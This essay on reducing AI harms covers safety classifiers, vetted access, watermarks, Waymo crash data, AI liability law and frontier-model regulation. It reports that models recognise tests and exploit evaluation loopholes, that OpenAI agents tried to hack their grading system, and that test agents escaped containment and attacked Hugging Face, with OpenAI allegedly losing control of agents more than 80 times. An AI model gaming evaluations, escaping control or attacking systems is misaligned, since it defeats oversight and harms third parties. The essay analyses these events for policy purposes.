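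No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final design in about 1,700 hours of trying. Experts outside the bounty programme found such methods against the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers tried two evasion methods on a test of difficult science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They worry that attackers will find methods that reduce accuracy less.

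### The use–misuse trade-off in numbers

Even with a tiny error rate, almost everyone a filter blocks may be innocent. Suppose that a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 and let 5 through. It will also block

0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

legitimate requests, or some 526 for each malicious one that it catches.

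Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If each wrongful block costs a legitimate user $2 of lost time, the 526 wrongful blocks for each malicious request caught cost about $1,050. That is far too much to spend on stopping one of the scam emails described earlier, which have an expected loss of 50 cents each. But if each malicious request had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $1 million per request, far more than the cost of the wrongful blocks.

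A more accurate filter can block far fewer legitimate requests for each malicious one it catches. If it still caught 95% of malicious requests but wrongly blocked only 0.05% of legitimate ones, it would stop about 5,000 legitimate requests, or 53 for each malicious request caught. Making the original filter stricter is much less attractive. If it caught 99% and wrongly blocked 2%, it would stop 4 more malicious requests and 150,000 more legitimate ones, or 37,500 for each additional malicious request caught.

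These averages also don't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. Suppose that 10,000 of the 10 million requests are about virology, and that these account for half of the more accurate filter's 5,000 wrongful blocks. The overall error rate is still 0.05%, but the filter wrongly blocks one in four virology requests.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A less capable model answered the blocked queries instead. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

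In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier and found in its own testing that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. A cut of that size would reduce the 50,000 wrongful blocks in the example to 7,500. The company also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful material, but it didn't report a rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gave up. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, where the company sees AI's greatest opportunity to do good.

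Safeguards against misuse can have other drawbacks too. According to Anthropic's help pages, the company charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model answers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Fable 5's users must also let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model. The model refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model, and some evaluators held back confidential questions because of the 30-day rule.

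### Vetted access

A developer can recover some of these lost uses by keeping the strict filter for the public and relaxing it for people who prove who they are. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a programme for cybersecurity. The company's strongest model for that work could find and fix weaknesses in software but also introduced new risks. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and to monitor how they used the tools. Anthropic has a similar Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.

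In the example, suppose professionals sent half of the 50,000 wrongly blocked requests, and vetting restores four fifths of those. Legitimate users get 20,000 requests back. The filter still wrongly blocks 30,000, or about 316 for each malicious request it catches, down from 526.

Vetting can also let the wrong person in. If one of the 100 malicious requests comes from a vetted account, perhaps because someone stole a password, the ratio barely changes, to 319. But that request reaches a model with fewer restrictions, and the person behind it has already deceived or stolen from someone. It could be more dangerous than several of the requests that the public filter misses, which is a good reason to keep monitoring vetted users after they pass the identity check.

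The 30,000 requests that the filter still blocks come from people outside the programme. Some are professionals who haven't been through the checks. Others are students, amateurs, or volunteers who maintain widely used software. This second group may have excellent reasons to ask, but no employer to vouch for them. The programme has vetted only a few thousand individuals, while OpenAI has more than a billion users. Big firms will probably find it easiest to get in because they have staff to handle the paperwork. There is also a political risk that once the most influential customers have access, the developer will hear fewer complaints about the public filter and have less reason to improve it.

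### Marks on AI-made content

A filter can't affect an image or message that has left the developer's servers, but a mark can still help people recognise it as AI-generated. One kind of mark is a signed record, attached to the file, of which tool made it. Anyone can check the signature, and altering the record invalidates the signature. However, a screenshot of the image doesn't include the record.

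The other kind is a watermark in the content itself. For text, one method uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary in half at every word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text but might make up 60% of marked text.

The test is far more reliable for a text of 1,000 words than for a short one. Ordinary writing contains, on average, 100 favoured words in every 200. A teacher who used 120 as the threshold for a 200-word essay would wrongly accuse about three in every thousand honest students and miss nearly half of the marked essays. In an ordinary 50-word message, 60% or more of the words will be favoured by chance about a tenth of the time, so the test is almost useless for short emails.

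Bernardi and colleagues list records of origin and tools for detecting AI content among possible defences against fake election material. Both depend on the developer's cooperation. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output, or rewrite the text until the mark is undetectable, so unmarked content may still be AI-generated. A mark is also weak evidence of dishonesty. A charity's appeal might have one because a volunteer used AI to correct the grammar, while a forgery made by hand would have none. Marks are most useful for a narrower purpose, such as letting a news agency show that a photograph came from its own camera.

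### Driverless cars

Most evidence about the safety of language models comes from attacks that testers staged. Driverless cars have data on actual injuries, which are the best available evidence that designers can make an AI product much safer than what it replaces.

Waymo's self-driving cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers. At the human rate, they would have been in 841 more injury crashes. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common than with human drivers.

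The human figure comes from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that last step, the human rate would be

3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 per million miles,

and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions another problem, which is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. But crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, which should depend much less on the number of passengers, were also 82% less common.

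A smaller outside study reached similar results. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on just 64 Waymo crashes and varied between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

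The study, *Rise of the machines*, also helps to explain the improvement. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. Good software can stop a car from making a drunk or tired driver's mistakes, but it has less influence over the driver behind.

Neither comparison covers freeway driving, where Waymo has had problems. It started offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. It suspended them nationwide in May 2026 because of incidents around construction zones, made changes, and gradually resumed them from late July. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, according to a recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).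 Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The department also cited an incident in which a car tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It later filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Each apparently covers its entire fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of November, one of the two still had no fix. For closed lanes, the remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from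 the freeway incidents.

This is close to a model case for a mitigation-first strategy. The regulator acted before anyone got hurt and banned only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, while Waymo kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It is still worrying that Waymo's corrections failed twice, and that its excellent record on city streets did not reveal a fault on freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the record is hard to interpret even for the roads it covers, because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Other companies' records are even harder to judge. IIHS points out that they must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

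### What testing can miss

A robotaxi does one job, and its engineers can list most of the situations it will meet, even if the car handles some of them badly. A general-purpose model might help with a tax return, a love letter and a chemistry experiment, and nobody can test all of its uses in advance. If a developer tries a million requests and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in a million. At a billion requests a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 failures daily. This bound only holds if the test requests resemble real ones, and they may differ, as Waymo's city miles differed from its freeway miles.

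Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to hack their grading system. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

A larger test doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and acts safely in all of those. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure, and running more tests will only give them a more precise estimate of the same wrong number. Waymo's crash figures deserve more trust than a language model's test scores, partly because a car can't detect that its crashes are being counted and drive more carefully in response.

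Developers can study how people actually use their models, as Anthropic did when it measured refusals on ordinary traffic. But real use provides much better data on refusals than on disasters, which should be rare and may leave no trace in the conversation. Studying it also means keeping people's private requests, and it often reveals a failure only after someone has been harmed. Developers can't study real use at all when an open-weight model runs on other people's computers.

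## Reducing harm through law

Law can require safeguards that developers might otherwise not build or might turn off. It can also reach people whom no developer controls, such as a teenager who uses an open-weight model at home to make fake nudes of a classmate. But a law does little unless someone can prove a violation, and the legal tools now used against AI harms differ mainly in what that proof involves.

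| Legal tool | What someone has to prove | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an act | A particular person did it, usually knowingly | Publishing sexual images without consent |
| Duty on a product or platform | A required feature was missing, or a deadline passed | Removing those images; protecting minors who use chatbots |
| Liability after harm | The company was at fault or its product was defective, and this caused the injury | Suits against OpenAI |
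| Duty to assess or disclose | A document is missing or false, or the company didn't follow it | Safety frameworks of AI developers; audits of hiring software |

### Sexual images made without consent

AI tools can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. According to the law firm WilmerHale's guide for companies, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), the Act also requires sites that mainly host their users' material to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this rule since 19 May 2026 and can seek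 $53,088 per violation.

The FTC has less to prove than a prosecutor. A prosecutor has to show who published the image, that they did it knowingly, and that the person in it hadn't consented. The FTC has to show that someone made a valid removal request and that the image was still online 48 hours later.

Prosecutors have won at least one conviction under the Take It Down Act. According to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), James Strahler, an Ohio man, used more than 100 AI models on his phone to make over 700 illegal images. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries and to other crimes, including cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge gave him 15 years. The Act allows at most two years when the victim is an adult and three when the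 victim is a minor, according to the National Law Review, so most of his sentence probably came from the other crimes.

In May, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline.

The best evidence that a legal deadline could change what platforms do comes from an experiment that predates the deadline. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how Qiwei Li and other researchers posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people on X. They reported half as copyright infringements, which platforms have a strong legal reason to act on, and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of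 the others in three weeks. This is a small test of one platform, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. It shows that X responded to a law with consequences, but not whether X now responds to the deadline.

When the rule took effect, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, looked for reporting forms on 16 platforms and found one on all except Apple's App Store. Providing a form is easier than removing images within 48 hours, and outsiders can't tell how many images are removed in that time without figures from the platforms. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to include removal requests in their transparency reports. Data on how common the abuse is would also help, but Bengio and colleagues found little that was systematic.

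The Act has a cost to lawful speech, which follows from how it treats mistakes. A platform that leaves up an unlawful image risks a fine, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith risks nothing. Suppose that removing a lawful picture costs the platform $1 in lost traffic, and that the FTC fines only one in a thousand failures to remove an unlawful one. The expected fine for ignoring a valid request is then about $53, so a platform that cares only about money will remove any picture with more than a

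1 ÷ 53 ≈ 1.9%

chance of being unlawful. At that threshold, it takes down about 52 lawful pictures for every unlawful one. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that she worries about false reports against trans people, sex workers and political speech. Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that the images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

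It also leaves most of the work to victims, who have to find the images, report them, check that the platform removed them, and start again when someone posts them on another site. Li told Hindi that policymakers should address this gap next.

Minnesota has tried to act before images are made by banning "nudification" technology itself. In July 2026, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick, in *nudify*, has no sympathy for such tools but thinks the law is badly drafted and far too broad. Unlike a ban on publishing an image, which concerns one picture of one person, a ban on a tool has to separate undressing software from ordinary image editors that can do the same thing, so the lawsuit raises the use–misuse trade-off again.

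### Chatbots and minors

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

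An investigator can check for the reminder SB 243 requires by opening an account as a 14-year-old and chatting for three hours. But the law doesn't require anyone to find out whether the reminder helps a lonely 14-year-old. Its duties towards minors also depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to find out users' ages.

Operators must file annual reports on crisis referrals, but the first aren't due until July 2027, so the law has been in force for most of a year without producing official figures. Those figures will be hard to interpret, because referrals could rise if chatbots got better at noticing distress or if more of their users were distressed.

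### Liability and the problem of causation

Under liability law, a court decides whether a company behaved carelessly or sold a defective product, and whether that caused the injury. This doesn't require a list of mandatory features or a prediction of the next harm, which is useful when a technology changes every few months. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does also has a reason to look for dangers that no legislator has thought of, much as the British boiler insurers did.

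Families and governments are now suing over alleged harms from chatbots. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists seven private suits in California, whose claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

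In a private lawsuit over a death, causation is usually the hardest element to prove. Many people who confide in a chatbot about suicide were already at risk. Responding to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. His parents argue that the chatbot drew him away from people who could have helped.

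Statistics alone rarely settle such a dispute. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. If r₀ is the rate of a harm among people who don't use a product and r₁ the rate among otherwise similar people who do, the share of users' injuries that the product caused is

(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁.

The probability that a product caused a particular injury exceeds one half only if the product more than doubles the risk. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 teenagers would seriously harm themselves in a given year without a chatbot, and 14 in 100,000 with one. The chatbot is responsible for 4 of every 14 cases, or 29%, so no family could win a lawsuit on these figures alone. Yet with 10 million teenage users, it would cause 400 serious injuries a year.

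Families suing a chatbot company have one big advantage over people who breathed in lead from exhaust fumes: the company stores the conversations, so a jury can read what the chatbot wrote. These records help most in the worst cases, where a transcript is shocking, and much less if thousands of transcripts are individually harmless but the users slowly become lonelier.

State governments can avoid some of the difficulty of proving causation by suing over what a company told the public. They can often win a consumer protection case by showing that a safety claim was misleading, without proving that it led to a particular death. British Columbia is pursuing a harder case against OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If causation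 is disputed, the parties may argue over what the police would have done if OpenAI had warned them.

Defendants can also settle before a court rules. Character.AI and Google did so in January 2026 with several families whose children had died or come to harm after using Character.AI's chatbots. The families received compensation sooner, but other companies learned little about what the law requires of them.

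Liability deters a company only up to the company's value. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion in damage, a court can collect at most a tenth of it, and the company doesn't bear the rest. Insurance would help only if somebody would insure losses that large. This is one reason to combine liability with duties that apply before anyone gets hurt.

### California's suit and the question of foreseeability

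Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's own suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Courts generally hold people responsible for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position would have expected. The case is therefore an early test of whether a developer should have expected its AI systems to do something nobody asked them to do.

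California could sue without a new AI law. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its law of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Nuisance law matters here because the attack hurt no one, and under that law a court can order a company to remove a danger before anyone is injured.

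Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task, removed safeguards from the experimental versions, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

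Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how the court describes it. It was easy to expect that agents with hacking skills would get out of a weak test environment and hack something, but much harder to expect that hundreds of them would coordinate an attack on a company nobody had mentioned. Courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, which favours the state. An incident is evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in July only if it had happened by then and the company knew, or should have known, about it, so the figure of 80 incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to remove some safeguards, because testers can't measure what a model can do if it refuses to try. That reason is a better justification for the missing refusals than for poor monitoring.

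OpenAI has replied publicly that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair political complaint, but it could backfire as a legal defence, because a problem the whole industry knows about is foreseeable. Showing that competitors are no more careful may not help either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugboat owners hadn't adopted radios.

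The complaint repeatedly stresses what OpenAI knew, probably because knowledge mattered in an earlier nuisance case. California courts held three manufacturers responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. Local governments sued in 2000, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. An AI case that took 19 years would span many generations of models, although a judge could order better containment much sooner.

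The focus on what a company knew may lead its lawyers to advise publishing less research on dangers, since that research could become the best evidence against it. The state's evidence, for example, includes OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. A legal duty to report incidents reduces this problem, because companies can then be penalized for staying silent.

### Duties on the developers of frontier models

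California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to write down how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Computation used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
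| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state only has to prove that a company broke its own framework, which is much easier than proving that a model is dangerous. But the company writes the framework, and a vague one is hard to violate. It is also hard to tell how much the law has changed what companies do, because Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

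SB 53's reporting duty has a gap. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue for years about whether it does. Near misses like this attack are the most useful incidents to learn from because they reveal a fault while it is still easy to fix.

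The European law, as written, is considerably stronger. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, while a single Californian fine is at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. Since 2 August, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web explained that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

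The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because agents from both companies had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. But the Act exempts research, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue this includes testing a model before release. If they are right, the strongest AI law in force doesn't apply at the stage where the most alarming incidents of 2026 took place.

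There has been so little enforcement to study that researchers have had to ask experts which duties work. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures and four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce it. Agreement was 70–86% for risk assessments before release, 62–87% for outside audits before release, and 66–75% for protecting whistleblowers.

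There are reasons to discount these expectations. The researchers picked the measures partly because experts had recommended them before, so broad approval isn't surprising. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry. Three members of the research team worked at the Future of Life Institute, which favours strict regulation and published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The differences between the most popular measures are too small to rank them with so few respondents. Most importantly, the researchers told respondents to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it.

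### Audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when those assumptions fail. Since July 2023, an employer that relies on automated software to screen candidates has had to commission an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software passes 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is

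20 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.67.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software.

Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The title reflects the researchers' inability to tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or didn't use software that it covers. The law applies only if the software largely replaces human judgment or outweighs the other criteria, and each employer decides for itself whether that is so.

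Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their ratios. The fine is $500 for a first violation and at most $1,500 for later ones, although fines can accrue daily. A published ratio of 0.67 could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit worth millions.

The city did little to change this calculation. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. When the department checked 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

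Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024, covering loans, housing and medical care as well as jobs. It required makers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the systems' effects. These duties were due to start in February 2026, but at a special session in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a narrower version and postponed the start to the end of June. Businesses that expected to bear the costs were well organised, while most of the people the law would protect didn't know that software was scoring them.

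### Why diffuse harms are harder for the law

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online knows that somebody wronged her and which site is showing the image, but an applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software usually just gets a polite email. She doesn't know that software was involved or how it scored her and the other applicants.

Even with all the data, she would struggle to prove her case. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply, and the software passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women. At the men's rate, 100 more women would have passed. But it rejected 800, so the chance that any one of them lost her place because of the bias is only

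100 ÷ 800 = 12.5%.

This is the same difficulty as with the chatbots, except that here there is usually no transcript. A small employer may also have too few applicants to show a pattern. If the software passes 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the impact ratio is still 0.67, but a gap of two people could easily be due to chance.

It may also be unclear whether anyone was wronged. The employer can reply that the software measures something the job requires, and American law accepts this defence if it is true. The employer and the software's maker can also blame each other, since the fault could lie in the software or in the settings the employer chose. Ordering a website to remove a picture doesn't require settling such questions.

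The law can address diffuse harms, mostly by combining many small claims or giving one body the power to investigate for everyone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man rejected for more than 100 jobs sued the company whose software many of those employers used. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed him to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. With enough applicants, a court can look for a pattern that no single rejection would reveal, and the applicants can sue one company because it supplied the software to so many employers. A regulator with access to the software's scores could look for the same pattern before any applicant had been rejected so many times, but New York's experience suggests that it would need staff, technical skill and a duty to investigate.

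## Reducing harm by strengthening defenders and public institutions

New York's hiring law depended on a city department that mostly waited for complaints. Many other defences against AI harms also depend on people outside the AI industry, including volunteers who maintain free software, power company engineers and officials who run unemployment insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on helping such people withstand and repair harm, instead of trying to limit who gets powerful AI.

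### The case against non-proliferation

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that governments couldn't keep powerful AI scarce for long, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost of training. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and inspectors who watch large data centres will miss models that can be trained without them. A government that kept trying to restrict access would have to impose ever harsher controls.

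They also consider a single barrier brittle. If a country's safety depends on a few companies keeping a model secure, one theft defeats the plan. Having only a few models is also a weakness, because a flaw in a dominant one could affect every product built on it. Similarly, many worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many machines ran it.

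Someone who obtains a dangerous model still has to carry out an attack. A bioterrorist needs materials and equipment, and restricting access to these also works against bioterrorists who don't use AI. In cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor think the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, currently favours defenders. A program's owner can use their full access to the code to find flaws and fix them.

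The brittleness argument is convincing against relying on one barrier, but much less so against using that barrier alongside others. Narayanan and Kapoor count removing dangerous knowledge from a model as non-proliferation, and they believe that such measures, with limited exceptions, make AI risks worse in the long run. That is hard to accept for a filter on virology data. Companies that sell DNA can still screen their orders when a developer filters its training data, so an attacker has to get past both. The filter makes things worse only if people who trust it neglect the screening, or if it badly damages legitimate research.

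They acknowledge that some resilience policies, such as encouraging open-weight models so that every defender has good tools, would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Thompson's objection and the reply

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects on jobs have so far been those of a normal technology, but he disagrees with them about safety. AI's capabilities can emerge during training without anyone having planned them, and even the developer may not know what a new model can do. Thompson thinks this makes AI different from earlier general-purpose technologies and justifies extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies may release.

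Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that their argument about slow economic change doesn't apply to attackers, because a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a bank may take years to reorganise itself around AI. Their confidence about misuse therefore has to come from the offence–defence balance and resilience.

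They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies that didn't cause the harm themselves, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The world accepted such measures for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, and could enforce them to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also ask how far supporters of restrictions would go, such as whether they would ban open-weight models or limit where researchers can work.

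The main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects people, so it is about the easiest case to choose. A model that could design a pathogen would be a much harder case.

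The reply is also weaker on Thompson's point about surprise. Backup generators and spare hospital beds help against almost anything, but many of the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as screening DNA orders, work only if someone has already identified the danger. The two sides agree more than they seem to about what to do next. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They doubt that it can give defenders more than a few months, so a lot depends on what defenders can do in that time.

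### The PHP emergency

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, a PHP developer fixing a problem found by an outside audit noticed signs of another. If a request used up PHP's memory at the wrong moment, the software could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody had a working attack. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), every possible fix had drawbacks, such as forcing changes on the makers of many add-ons. The security team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that funds PHP's development, calls the delay "a structural failure".

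The flaw became urgent on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with the help of AI, reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. PHP's developers began preparing a fix in secret, so that the largest web hosts could install it before attackers learned of the flaw. They planned to publish the fix on 22 October.

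The flaw didn't quite stay secret until the fix was released. The first attempted attacks came on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Three days later, the reference numbers of this flaw and a related one began circulating online. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The PHP Foundation says the software company Chainguard then released files containing the fix early on 21 October, which let attackers study it while everyone else was still waiting. PHP's developers published the fix later that day.

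Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks were among them, and that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Four days later, the only confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

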